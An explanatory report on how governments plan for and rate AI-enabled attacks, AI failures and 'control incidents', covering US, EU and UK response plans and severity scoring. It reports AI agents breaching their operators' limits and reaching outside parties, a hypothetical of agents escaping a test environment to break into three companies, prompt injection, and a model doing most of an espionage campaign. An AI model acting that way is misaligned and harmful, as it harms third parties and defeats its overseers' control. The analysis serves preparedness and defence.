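# Government contingency plans and incident playbooks for AI-enabled attacks and failures

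## What is an AI emergency, and what is a response plan for?

An AI emergency is an event in which artificial intelligence causes serious harm, or helps people cause it, and the affected company or town cannot cope alone. Governments prepare for such events much as they prepare for floods and power cuts, by writing down in advance who will take charge, whom they will call and what they will do first. Most of these plans for AI are recent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the incident response doctrine that US agencies and firms already use. It gave part of the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for government and industry. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, published guidance with two security agencies that October, and in November listed the documents it still plans to write.

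### Four kinds of event

Officials use the word "incident" for events that have little in common. In an *AI-enabled attack*, people use AI to do harm faster, more widely or with less skill. In August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US agencies warned of attackers who used AI-generated scripts to scout Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

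In an *attack on an AI system*, the AI is the target. An attacker might steal a model, add false records to its training data, or hide a command in a web page that an AI assistant will read and act on (a prompt injection).

An *AI failure* can happen without an attacker. For example, if a hospital's scheduling software depends on a single AI supplier and that supplier's service goes down, the wards go back to paper.

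In a *control incident*, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. During 2026, agents in training or testing reached outside parties including the AI-hosting company Hugging Face and the Australian government's Medicare portal, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security firm executive. An operator who notices in time can shut the agent down. The event becomes a *loss of control* if people can no longer reliably direct, contain or shut down the system, or can do so only at extreme cost.

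NIST's own staff began with a coarser sorting. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI and another for harm done by AI. The second category includes a state running hacking operations through a chatbot account, a criminal seeking help with a bioweapon, and a model making things up. The paper separates misuse from malfunction within that category, which matters a good deal to responders because arrest is an option only when a criminal has misused the model. Control incidents had no category of their own in May but received a formal definition five months later.

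These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Under the October guidance, an agent that misbehaves because of a prompt injection counts as instructed, so the event is an attack on an AI system rather than a control incident. At first, the victim knows only that someone or something is inside the network. It may take a long investigation to establish whether the intruder is a criminal, a hijacked agent or an agent acting on no one's orders.

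### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

US agencies call the last kind of event an "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, and the term comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* carries the full text. Agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in reports, websites, policy documents and letters. Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The change doesn't apply to statutes, and agencies need not rewrite older documents, so an American playbook from 2025 uses "AI" and its companion from late 2026 uses "SI". NIST's AI centre changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in the same months.

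The order defines SI as the same systems that the existing statutory definition of AI covers, until Congress or a later presidential action replaces that definition. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is, and an SI control incident can involve a quite ordinary agent. This usage is awkward because, as the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé objects in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, "superintelligence" has long meant an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every domain.

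### Plans, playbooks and the duty to report

A *response plan* sets out who does what in a class of emergencies and how they coordinate. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which supports US states and towns in disasters, describes how to write one in *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021). Planners write a base plan and attach an *annex* for each function or hazard that needs special treatment. FEMA's table of contents lists annexes for hurricanes, pandemics, dam failures, civil unrest, power outages and cyber incidents, but none for AI, though a closing heading for "additional hazards" leaves room for one. FEMA also tells planners that a plan is not a script to follow to the letter, and that the relationships people form while writing it matter as much as the document.

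A *playbook* is more detailed and gives concrete steps for one kind of incident, such as which account to cut off, which logs to save and whom to ring. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard guide to the subject, describes playbooks as a convenient format for procedures that sit under an organisation's general policy. That policy should also set out who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and how staff estimate an incident's severity. Many governments make that estimate with a *severity scale*, a set of levels that ranks incidents by their actual or possible consequences. A duty officer can use it to decide when to wake a minister.

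A *notification rule*, which obliges a company to tell an authority about an incident within a set time, is different from a response plan, though people easily confuse the two. Slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe reporting as a one-way flow of information from industry to a regulator after the event, for the purpose of oversight. Response means containing the incident and recovering from it in real time, while the company's own teams and the affected parties share information with one another. The slides include a warning against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond.

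If a developer finds its agent inside a stranger's servers, a notification rule requires it to report the incident to a regulator. The rule does not settle who contacts the servers' owner, who cuts off the agent's access, or whether anyone in government may order the developer to switch the model off. The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigns for AI emergency planning, makes the same complaint about the laws of California, New York and the European Union (New York's takes effect only in January 2027). These laws require reports, but no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The distinction between reporting an incident and responding to it carries some weight because two groups with different interests both make it: The Future Society wants more government planning, and the Forum's members are the firms that would have to file the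 reports.

Reporting still matters because a government cannot activate a response plan for an event it doesn't know about. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened.

### Phases and layers

The usual phases of a response come from cybersecurity. NIST's 2012 guide arranged them in a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that informed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were fairly rare then, and a team usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so their 2025 revision replaced the cycle with six continuous functions. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Staff pass on lessons as soon as they learn them.

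The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) builds on that revision. It groups its advice under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes what falls under each.

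- Prepare: list the systems and their risks, and give agents as few privileges as the work allows.
- Detect: watch the agents' behaviour continuously.
- Respond: isolate the affected systems, revoke credentials, and look for the root cause as well as the hole the agent used.
- Recover: return to normal by procedures that staff tested beforehand, and record which risks remain.
- Report: tell the affected parties, the authorities where the law requires it, and the public where appropriate.

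Reporting is last on the list, but the agencies advise developers to report as early as they can. According to iXBT, the document contains no fundamentally new methods of defence and is useful because it puts existing practice on one checklist.

Several layers of organisation act in these phases, starting with the company. Its leaders may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service, its incident handlers verify what has happened and limit the damage, and its lawyers and press officers deal with people outside the company. A cloud provider under contract may notice trouble before its customers do, because it can compare activity across all of them. There is often a sector body above the company, such as the centres through which banks or utilities exchange warnings. National government adds intelligence, policing and emergency powers. An international channel carries warnings to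 other states whose networks or citizens are at risk.

FEMA's general principle for moving up through the layers is that most operations start locally and expand as the affected place needs more help. With AI it is less clear where "locally" is, because a control incident can harm a victim who has never dealt with the developer. In a self-check for companies, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks whether their plans cover whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems.

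### One plan for many causes

Under the *all-hazards* principle, emergency managers write one plan for many kinds of disaster because the consequences are similar. A hospital that loses power needs generators, fuel and somewhere to send its patients, whether the cause is a storm, sabotage or faulty software. FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) is organized this way, with chapters on the elements that belong in any plan and another on what is specific to certain hazards.

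All-hazards planners use risk analysis to decide where to direct money and attention, because no jurisdiction could afford to plan for everything, as Government Technology's *All-Hazards Doesn't Mean Plan for Everything* points out. In an executive order of 18 March 2025, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, President Trump nonetheless told his national security adviser to review preparedness policy and recommend changes that would "move away from an all-hazards approach". For critical infrastructure, he asked for a "risk-informed approach" instead. The order did not itself repeal any plan. The contrast it draws is odd, because FEMA described its method as both "risk-based" and "all-hazard" in a single sentence in 1996.

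In an AI emergency, the principle helps planners much more with the consequences than with the cause. Backup generators work regardless of what cut the power, but someone must also stop whatever is doing the damage, and AI may strain the usual arrangements for doing that in three ways.

Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and NIST concluded that response cycles for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when AI is involved. These are opinions from a workshop of over 400 people, not measurements. If they are right, a plan that begins with a conference call among agency heads starts too late, and its writers would have to decide in advance which shutdowns a duty officer or an automatic control may carry out alone.

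Many incidents might also happen at once. One group with good AI tools could attack a hundred utilities, and one defective model could fail every customer that relies on it. Local responders count on help from other places, which can spare it only if they aren't dealing with incidents of their own. There is little evidence that anyone has prepared for this. In its self-check, the SANS Institute asks whether a team has rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week, which shows only that practitioners have thought of the problem. It also asks whether responders who use AI to analyse an attack could switch to a model under their own control if the provider refused to process their files partway through.

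An AI emergency may also have an adversary or cause that is not human. RockCyber, a consultancy with services to sell, argues in *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) that existing incident plans assume a human adversary. This is partly right, since all seven examples of a cybersecurity incident that Nelson and colleagues give involve an attacker. But the statutory definition they quote is wider. It covers any occurrence that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", and any violation of security or acceptable-use policies. An AI agent that breaks into a server would seem to fit this definition, but a secure hospital system that gives wrong answers fits much less well.

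The practical differences may matter more than the legal ones. Responders often contain an intrusion by isolating the infected machine, but an AI agent may hold credentials for several connected services and keep operating through them. AI systems can also behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports both points from the same workshop.

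### Four questions for every plan

The documents that governments have produced differ so much in form that a comparison needs fixed questions.

*Which events does the plan cover?* A cyber plan may fit an AI-enabled attack closely but not cover an AI failure in which nobody broke into a system.

*Who activates it?* Activation is the decision to put a plan or a coordinating group into operation. A specific person or body needs the power to make that decision and a threshold for making it, often a level on a severity scale.

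Some documents prescribe detailed steps, down to the handling of individual credentials, while others name a lead agency and leave the remaining decisions until an incident happens.

Many of the texts on AI are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without penalty. A plan may also cover only one country or one industry, or stop applying once the damage spreads from one organisation to another. The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. TechRadar's contributor checked the outside parties those agents had reached and found that none of them was training or evaluating such agents at the time.

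## How do national cyber response plans deal with attacks carried out with AI?

Most attacks that people carry out with AI are still hacking, and governments already have plans for hacking. The American plan is based on PPD-41, an order that President Obama signed in July 2016. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. This definition doesn't depend on the attacker's technique, so it covers intrusions run by a language model as well as those done by hand.

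US agencies handle the vast majority of incidents under ordinary policy. They reserve special procedures for a *significant cyber incident*, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Several related incidents can qualify together even if none would alone. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) automatically classifies a breach as significant if it counts as a "major incident" under the separate rules for federal networks.

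### Four lines of effort

Federal agencies divide their work on an incident into *lines of effort*, which run at the same time. The 2016 directive has three for every incident and adds a fourth when a federal agency is the victim. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft that would replace the 2016 plan, treats all four as standard.

| Line of effort | Who leads | Main tasks |
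|---|---|---|
| Asset response | CISA | Help victims protect and repair their systems; find others with the same weakness |
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint investigative task force | Collect evidence, identify the attackers, disrupt them |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its cyber threat centre | Share and analyse intelligence; find gaps in what is known |
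| Affected entity response | The victim organisation | Keep operating, meet legal duties, deal with staff, customers and the press |

Military and intelligence networks are exceptions. US Cyber Command leads on the former and the intelligence agencies' own security centre on the latter.

If the victim is a private company, the government typically plays no part in the fourth line of effort. Federal responders also generally leave it to the victim to tell other affected companies and the public. This approach is easy to defend when an incident affects one company, but it looks riskier when the same AI tool is being used against one target after another and the first victim would rather keep quiet. The draft partly addresses this risk because the FBI and CISA are both supposed to notify organisations that may not know they have been compromised.

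### How a Cyber Unified Coordination Group forms and dissolves

Policy on significant incidents belongs to the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee with a White House chair and senior members from the main security, diplomatic and economic departments. For day-to-day operations, the directive provides for a temporary body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. There are three ways to set one up:

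- The Cyber Response Group directs agencies to form one, or one of the two senior committees of the National Security Council (the Principals and the Deputies) does so.
- Two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group ask for one.
- A significant incident affects a company that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as critical, in the sense that a cyber incident there could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects. Agencies must then form a group.

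The second route is the easiest because the FBI and CISA could start a group together without the president or a cabinet meeting. Neither the directive nor the 2024 draft sets a time limit for any of the three routes.

A group normally includes the three federal lead agencies and the department responsible for each affected industry, such as Energy for the power grid. The directive allows states, companies and foreign governments to join as the incident requires, though the draft allows non-federal participation only "in limited circumstances". The group has no powers of its own. Every agency keeps its legal authority and control of its people and equipment, and companies cooperate voluntarily.

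The group also covers only the cyber side of an attack. If hackers cut off a city's water, it responds to the intrusion, while a separate group under older disaster rules helps the people without water. The White House told agencies to combine the two groups in such cases.

Each agency must prepare *enhanced coordination procedures*, which provide dedicated leaders, staff and facilities for incidents beyond its normal capacity. A group dissolves when the agencies no longer need these procedures, or when the response no longer needs more than one agency's authorities, capabilities or resources. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, with a report due within 30 days. Agencies must change their own plans where the report shows a need.

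### A draft that never mentions AI

The 2016 annex gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to produce a national plan along these lines, which became the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for an update. CISA (2024) released a draft on 16 December 2024 and extended the deadline for comments from 15 January to 14 February 2025.

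The draft is a framework for coordination, and CISA cautions that it is not a step-by-step manual. Its most useful part is a set of tables that show who makes each decision. The agencies in the Cyber Response Group decide an incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. The plan applies only to incidents at or above the third-lowest of six severity levels. CISA decides whether to convene companies and agencies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry. Once the coordination group is formed, it sets the priorities, and the lead agencies decide when the response is over.

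Extra funding requires a separate decision. If other resources are likely to fall short, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, can declare a significant incident, which opens a response and recovery fund. The declaration expires after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it.

The text of the 42-page draft does not mention AI, and its list of legal authorities includes none specific to AI. On the opening page, CISA highlights the threat from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that hides in American infrastructure to prepare for a conflict. The draft names internet providers, managed service providers and cloud providers among the firms that might help, but not AI developers. A developer could still be included as a "relevant vendor" or a "technology ecosystem company". CISA issued a separate playbook for AI in January 2025.

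CISA also left room to add AI later, promising annexes for individual sectors and "contingency-specific plans". Its list of remaining work includes a process for scoring severity, secure communication tools for use during an incident, and a concept of operations for the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House had already ordered that concept of operations in 2016, also within 180 days.

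CISA appears never to have finished the update. Its web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still presented the text as a draft in August 2025, six months after comments closed. In late November 2026, after a week of bank trouble, grounded flights and a long Microsoft outage, *Newsweek* reported on American plans for a "black" cyberattack, the highest level on the severity scale. The account that the Greek news site ot.gr relayed on 28 November rests on the 2016 plan and the 2024 draft rather than a new plan. It describes the ordinary response, with a coordination group, the FBI handling the threat and CISA giving technical help. US officials had found no evidence that a coordinated or malicious act caused the wider disruption.

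### GTG-1002 under the American plan

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign that is a good test of national response plans because it is among the best-documented attacks carried out mostly by AI. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

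According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Some of the credentials it listed as obtained did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. These are the company's own figures, and it did not name the victims.

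Under the draft, the detection phase begins when someone identifies an incident that could warrant using the plan. In this case, Anthropic identified the incident in mid-September 2025. The plan does not require anyone to report incidents, so any federal response depended on the company or a victim choosing to contact the government. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

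The first federal agency to learn of the attack would have had to alert the others quickly. The Cyber Response Group's members would then have judged the attack's severity from its effect on the nation, the intelligence, the geopolitical context and the views of each industry's lead department. CISA would have considered whether to bring the targets and their suppliers together.

CISA would have offered technical help to American victims that asked for it, and looked for others exposed to the same methods. The FBI would have gathered evidence and looked for ways to disrupt the group, although Anthropic had already taken the most effective step by closing the accounts. The intelligence agencies would have tested the attribution to China. Each victim would have run its own recovery, and the State Department would have helped coordinate with foreign governments.

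Anthropic fits awkwardly into this scheme. The attackers misused its service without breaking into its systems, so it was not a victim in the usual sense, yet it held the logs of the whole operation. Any sensible coordination group would have wanted to include the company, but the draft does not specifically provide for this.

On the published facts, the most likely outcome for GTG-1002 is coordination at the plan's lower tier without a formal coordination group, and no agency appears to have announced one. The agencies could lawfully have formed a group, since a request from two of them is enough, even in a case of espionage. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office formed one in December 2020 for the SolarWinds intrusions, in which Russian spies reached federal agencies and companies through a tampered software update. But SolarWinds compromised about nine federal agencies and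 a hundred companies, while GTG-1002 succeeded against only a handful of targets. A group would have been required only if the incident was significant and one of the victims was on the Secretary's list of critical companies.

These decisions would have depended little on how much of the work Claude did. The agencies would have had the same grounds to act if 30 human hackers had broken into the same organisations and taken the same files.

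### How the EU and the UK activate a response

The European Union's equivalent is its cyber crisis blueprint, a nonbinding recommendation that the member states' ministers adopted in the Council in June 2025 to replace one from 2017. It arranges existing bodies in layers because national governments keep most of the power to respond. National incident response teams share technical information through their own network. Above them, EU-CyCLONe links the authorities that manage cyber crises in each member state, prepares a shared picture of the damage and advises political leaders. In a full crisis, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency can activate the EU's general arrangements for political crisis response, which also cover events such as pandemics.

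In the EU, the trigger is also the effect of the attack. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, an incident is "large-scale" if it causes more disruption than one member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two. This definition gives more weight to spread across borders than the American one does. That might make it well suited to AI-enabled campaigns, which can add targets in another country with little extra effort.

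Britain has fewer layers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts incidents into six categories and coordinates the government's work on the serious ones. In a national emergency, ministers take charge through COBR, the crisis committee that also meets for floods and terrorist attacks. The NCSC also advises victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* describes a July 2026 document that divides the response into three stages. In the first hours and days, the organisation takes defensive action and controls communications. It then restores the minimum it needs to operate, and after that it rebuilds more slowly. The centre's technology chief for the economy and society, named only as Ralph B, wants organisations to rehearse shutdowns and actually rebuild systems from backups, because he thinks this prepares people better than a tabletop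 discussion.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that AI already leaves defenders less time to detect and contain an attack. In July it also announced plans for a national defence capability run by AI agents, because it expects attackers will soon manage "fully autonomous attacks" from the first intrusion to the last. The plan is meant to match the attackers' speed, but it does not change who convenes COBR, the government's emergency committee, or when.

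### Do these plans need anything about AI?

There is a reasonable case for leaving AI out of these plans, based on the same all-hazards reasoning that emergency managers apply to storms and sabotage. A plan that named techniques would also become outdated quickly. The best evidence for this view comes from CISA's own alert of 30 November 2026 on *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agency found these tools change neither the attackers' techniques nor the weaknesses they exploit. Much of its advice would have been familiar years ago, such as patching dangerous vulnerabilities first, putting fewer machines on the open internet, and keeping logs where an intruder can't alter them. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts,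 and *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes all of them as warnings about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

The other side, however, worries about that speed and reach. CISA had by then responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but it declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

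The FBI has published more detail about one of the tools, ARTEX, which is open-source software that attackers connect to a language model of their choice. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports from the bureau's alert of 13 November 2026 that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical skill could run several complex operations at once. In one case, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and through them gained access to more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The security firm CrowdStrike had earlier reported that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

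The victim's own staff are responsible for containing an attack in its first hours, whether or not it involves AI. No committee in Washington will assess an incident's severity and stop the intrusion within three hours, nor was it ever meant to, and a national plan that promised otherwise would mislead people. CISA's November alert accordingly tells organisations to name in advance the people authorised to contain an attack. Elastic, which sells security software, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If that is typical, even a company's internal approval chain is too slow, let alone an interagency one.

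National coordination is also supposed to warn the next victims quickly, but the ARTEX record is discouraging. Attackers had used the tool since at least August, and the FBI issued its public alert in mid-November, at least ten weeks later. At the pace CrowdStrike reported, one group could have run through several hundred targets in that time. The FBI may well have warned some of them privately, and good attribution takes time, but ten weeks is a long delay against a tool this fast. Under the directive, an incident counts as significant if it is likely to cause harm, so officials don't have to wait for damage. Early in a campaign, however, they may see only a few scattered intrusions, which makes the likely harm hard to judge.

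Attacks with many victims raise a different problem. The directive allows for "related" incidents that are significant only in combination, and a single group's 140 breaches would presumably count as related. But the FBI attributes the ARTEX attacks to a variety of actors. If fifty unconnected criminals used the same free tool against fifty small hospitals, it is unclear from the directive whether the shared tool would make those incidents related, though one sentence in the plan could settle this. If it would not, each incident may stay below the threshold even though the total harm is national.

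If several significant incidents happened at once, the same few agencies would also have to lead the response to all of them. Enhanced coordination procedures let each agency add staff, and the Cyber Response Group can set priorities from the White House. Neither the directive nor the draft explains how the FBI or CISA should divide its resources among several coordination groups at the same time.

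That November, the US government mostly announced help with preparation. The FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign that officials called a "whole-of-government effort" (Caputo, 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*). All 55 of the bureau's field offices are taking part, and the help is open to county governments and police departments as well as the largest companies (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*). The campaign's advice includes defending "at machine speed" and keeping operations going through disruption. The administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 also directs agencies to adopt AI-powered defences, though Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* found relatively little in it about how to do so. These measures may reduce the number of emergencies, but they do not change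 who decides what during one.

On balance, the plans need three provisions that AI has made urgent: a rule for handling many small incidents that involve the same tool, a faster way to issue a public warning, and a named contact at each company that runs the models. They can do without a chapter on AI techniques. A named contact would have worked well against GTG-1002, whose access depended on accounts that one company could close. It would help less against ARTEX. The FBI found that ARTEX's users mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. Amazon's researchers watched other attackers charge their AI use to stolen access keys and use the AI to search for more keys. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating, and by early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles on the open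 internet.

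## Who decides how serious an AI incident is, and what does the decision trigger?

American agencies must agree on an attack's severity rating before they treat it as a national matter. They rate it from 0 to 5 on the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which the federal cyber centres adopted under PPD-41. The centres designed the schema for hacking, but agencies would also use it if the intruder were an AI agent.

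### The American scale

Officials rate an incident by its likely effect on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. The wording below comes from CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in force since April 2017, and the match of numbers to colours comes from ot.gr.

| Level | Colour | Name | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
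| 0 | White | Baseline | "Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event" |
| 1 | Green | Low | "Unlikely to impact" the listed interests |
| 2 | Yellow | Medium | "May impact" them |
| 3 | Orange | High | "Likely to result in a demonstrable impact" on them |
| 4 | Red | Severe | "Likely to result in a significant impact" on them, leaving out public confidence |
| 5 | Black | Emergency | "Poses an imminent threat" to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |

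The 2016 edition of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* classes an incident as a significant cyber incident from level 3 upwards. The terms are confusing, because a "significant" incident needs only a "demonstrable" impact, while a "significant impact" puts it at level 4. The numbering can also mislead people, because the plan's annexes set the cyber levels beside the activation levels for physical disasters, where 1 is the worst. An emergency manager who hears "level 1" should ask which scale it refers to.

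In its 2024 draft, CISA describes the schema as a qualitative baseline for discussion and warns against using it as a quantitative risk tool. Many of the agencies responsible for particular industries have since written their own versions. Officials should consult these too, because a level 3 incident at a bank may differ from one at a water company.

Under the 2016 plan, the three federal centres that lead the response assess severity together, and they can ask the affected industry for its view. That rule presumably still applies, although the unfinished 2024 draft would give the decision to the Cyber Response Group. The older rule is probably better for fast attacks, because one of the three centres, the FBI's task force, runs a command centre around the clock, whereas the Cyber Response Group is a White House committee that has to be gathered first.

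The level triggers less than people might expect from its colour. According to CISA, agencies may use some of the plan's coordinating structures at level 2 and will typically use all of them at level 3. At level 3 they may also form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but they usually don't need to.

Federal agencies that suffer a breach must notify CISA within an hour of identifying the incident, and CISA returns a risk rating within another hour. If the rating is orange or higher, CISA suggests that the agency call it a "major incident", which would require the agency to inform Congress. But the breached agency makes the final decision, and it has reasons to prefer a lower label. These guidelines are voluntary for private companies.

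### From an incident to a score

CISA's one-hour rating comes from a separate tool, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which produces a number from 0 to 100 and then a colour. Its colours match the schema's except at the bottom, where the scoring system adds a blue rank for minor events above the white one for negligible events. Analysts answer questions in eight categories:

- Functional impact: how far the victim's services suffered.
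- Information impact: which data or systems the victim lost.
- Recoverability: how predictable the recovery is, and whether it needs outside help.
- Location of observed activity: how deep the intruder got, from the outer edge of an office network to the safety systems of a plant.
- Observed activity: what stage the intrusion reached.
- Actor characterization: what type of intruder was involved.
- Cross-sector dependency: how much other industries rely on the victim.
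- Potential impact: what a total loss of the victim's services would do to the country.

CISA's own staff assess the last three, and the reporting agency doesn't have to supply them.

The OSCE, a European security organisation that has compared national classification systems, describes the calculation as a weighted arithmetic mean. Each answer *i* has a score *r*ᵢ and each category a weight *w*ᵢ. The analyst multiplies the two and adds up the results:

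*T* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₈*r*₈

To place the total on the scale from 0 to 100, the analyst subtracts the lowest total that the answers allow and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

Score = 100 × (*T* − *T*min) / (*T*max − *T*min)

If every answer already has a score between 0 and 100 and the weights add up to 1, the score is just *T*.

Anyone can enter answers into US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but the agency warns that the demo's values are notional and that its internal configuration differs. Without the real weights, outsiders can follow the scoring method but can't reproduce the agency's rating, so a company rated yellow can't check why it wasn't rated orange.

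### Three companies and hardly any damage

Suppose an AI developer is testing agents on hacking problems in a closed environment. The agents find a way out, which nobody told them to do. They use leaked passwords to enter the office networks of a software firm, a retailer and a haulage company, and copy some internal documents from each. They delete nothing, and no service stops. The developer notices after two days and shuts the agents down.

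One way to score this event is to give all eight categories the same weight and space the answers in each category evenly from 0 to 100, in CISA's order. The answers for observed activity can be the four stages of the US intelligence community's threat framework: preparation, engagement, presence and effect. The values for the three categories that CISA's staff assess are guesses. For comparison, the same method can be used to score an attack in which criminals wipe a regional hospital's patient record system.

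| Category | Agents in three companies | Score | Hospital records wiped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | No impact to services | 14 | Denial of critical services | 100 |
| Information impact | Proprietary information breach | 43 | Destruction of critical system | 100 |
| Recoverability | Regular | 0 | Supplemented | 33 |
| Location | Business network | 17 | Critical systems | 83 |
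| Observed activity | Presence | 67 | Effect | 100 |
| Actor | Unclear | 50 | Criminal | 50 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Low | 20 | Low | 20 |
| Potential impact | Low | 20 | Moderate | 40 |
| **Average** | | **29** | | **66** |

The agents score 29. By the schema's wording, the event would be level 1 or perhaps level 2, and the hospital attack could plausibly reach level 3.

If the developer tried to shut the agents down and failed, only the recoverability category would clearly change. It would move from "regular" to "extended" because nobody could predict when the companies would be rid of the intruders, and the score would rise to 37. If CISA also gave the actor category its maximum, on the view that an uncontrollable agent is the most worrying kind of intruder, the score would be 43. Both scores are still far below the score for criminals who damage one hospital.

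Different weights would change these numbers but would not add the missing question. The top answer under functional impact includes the words "loss of control", but it refers to a victim losing control of its own critical system. Potential impact measures what would happen if the victim went out of service, not what the agents could do next. The country could manage for a while without one haulage company.

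Incidents with several victims are also hard to score. According to LIFARS's *Scoring System Cyber Incident* (2018), a security firm's summary, the scoring system did not account for simultaneous compromises and left them to human judgment. In the OSCE's more favourable account, officials also assess whether incidents are connected and how to combine them in a campaign. Either way, the formula itself averages over categories, so whether three companies or three hundred score 29 points each, the score remains 29.

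The score ranks incidents by who needs help today, as its designers intended. Responders have to ration their staff, and the hospital needs them more urgently than three companies whose documents somebody copied. But the agents' escape is alarming because it raises doubt about whether the developer can contain the next, more capable set, and the score doesn't measure that.

Officials can also depart from the score, because the schema's wording covers what is "likely" and what is "imminent". A team that expected the same agents to do worse within days could argue for level 3. Fear of a different escape next year would be a weaker argument, because the rating applies to the current incident.

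### Britain ranks by the size of the victim

The British system has six categories, with 1 as the most serious. The table paraphrases NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*.

| Category | Kind of event | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers through COBR, with the NCSC coordinating |
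| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC, with COBR if necessary |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
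| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement, probably regional or local police |
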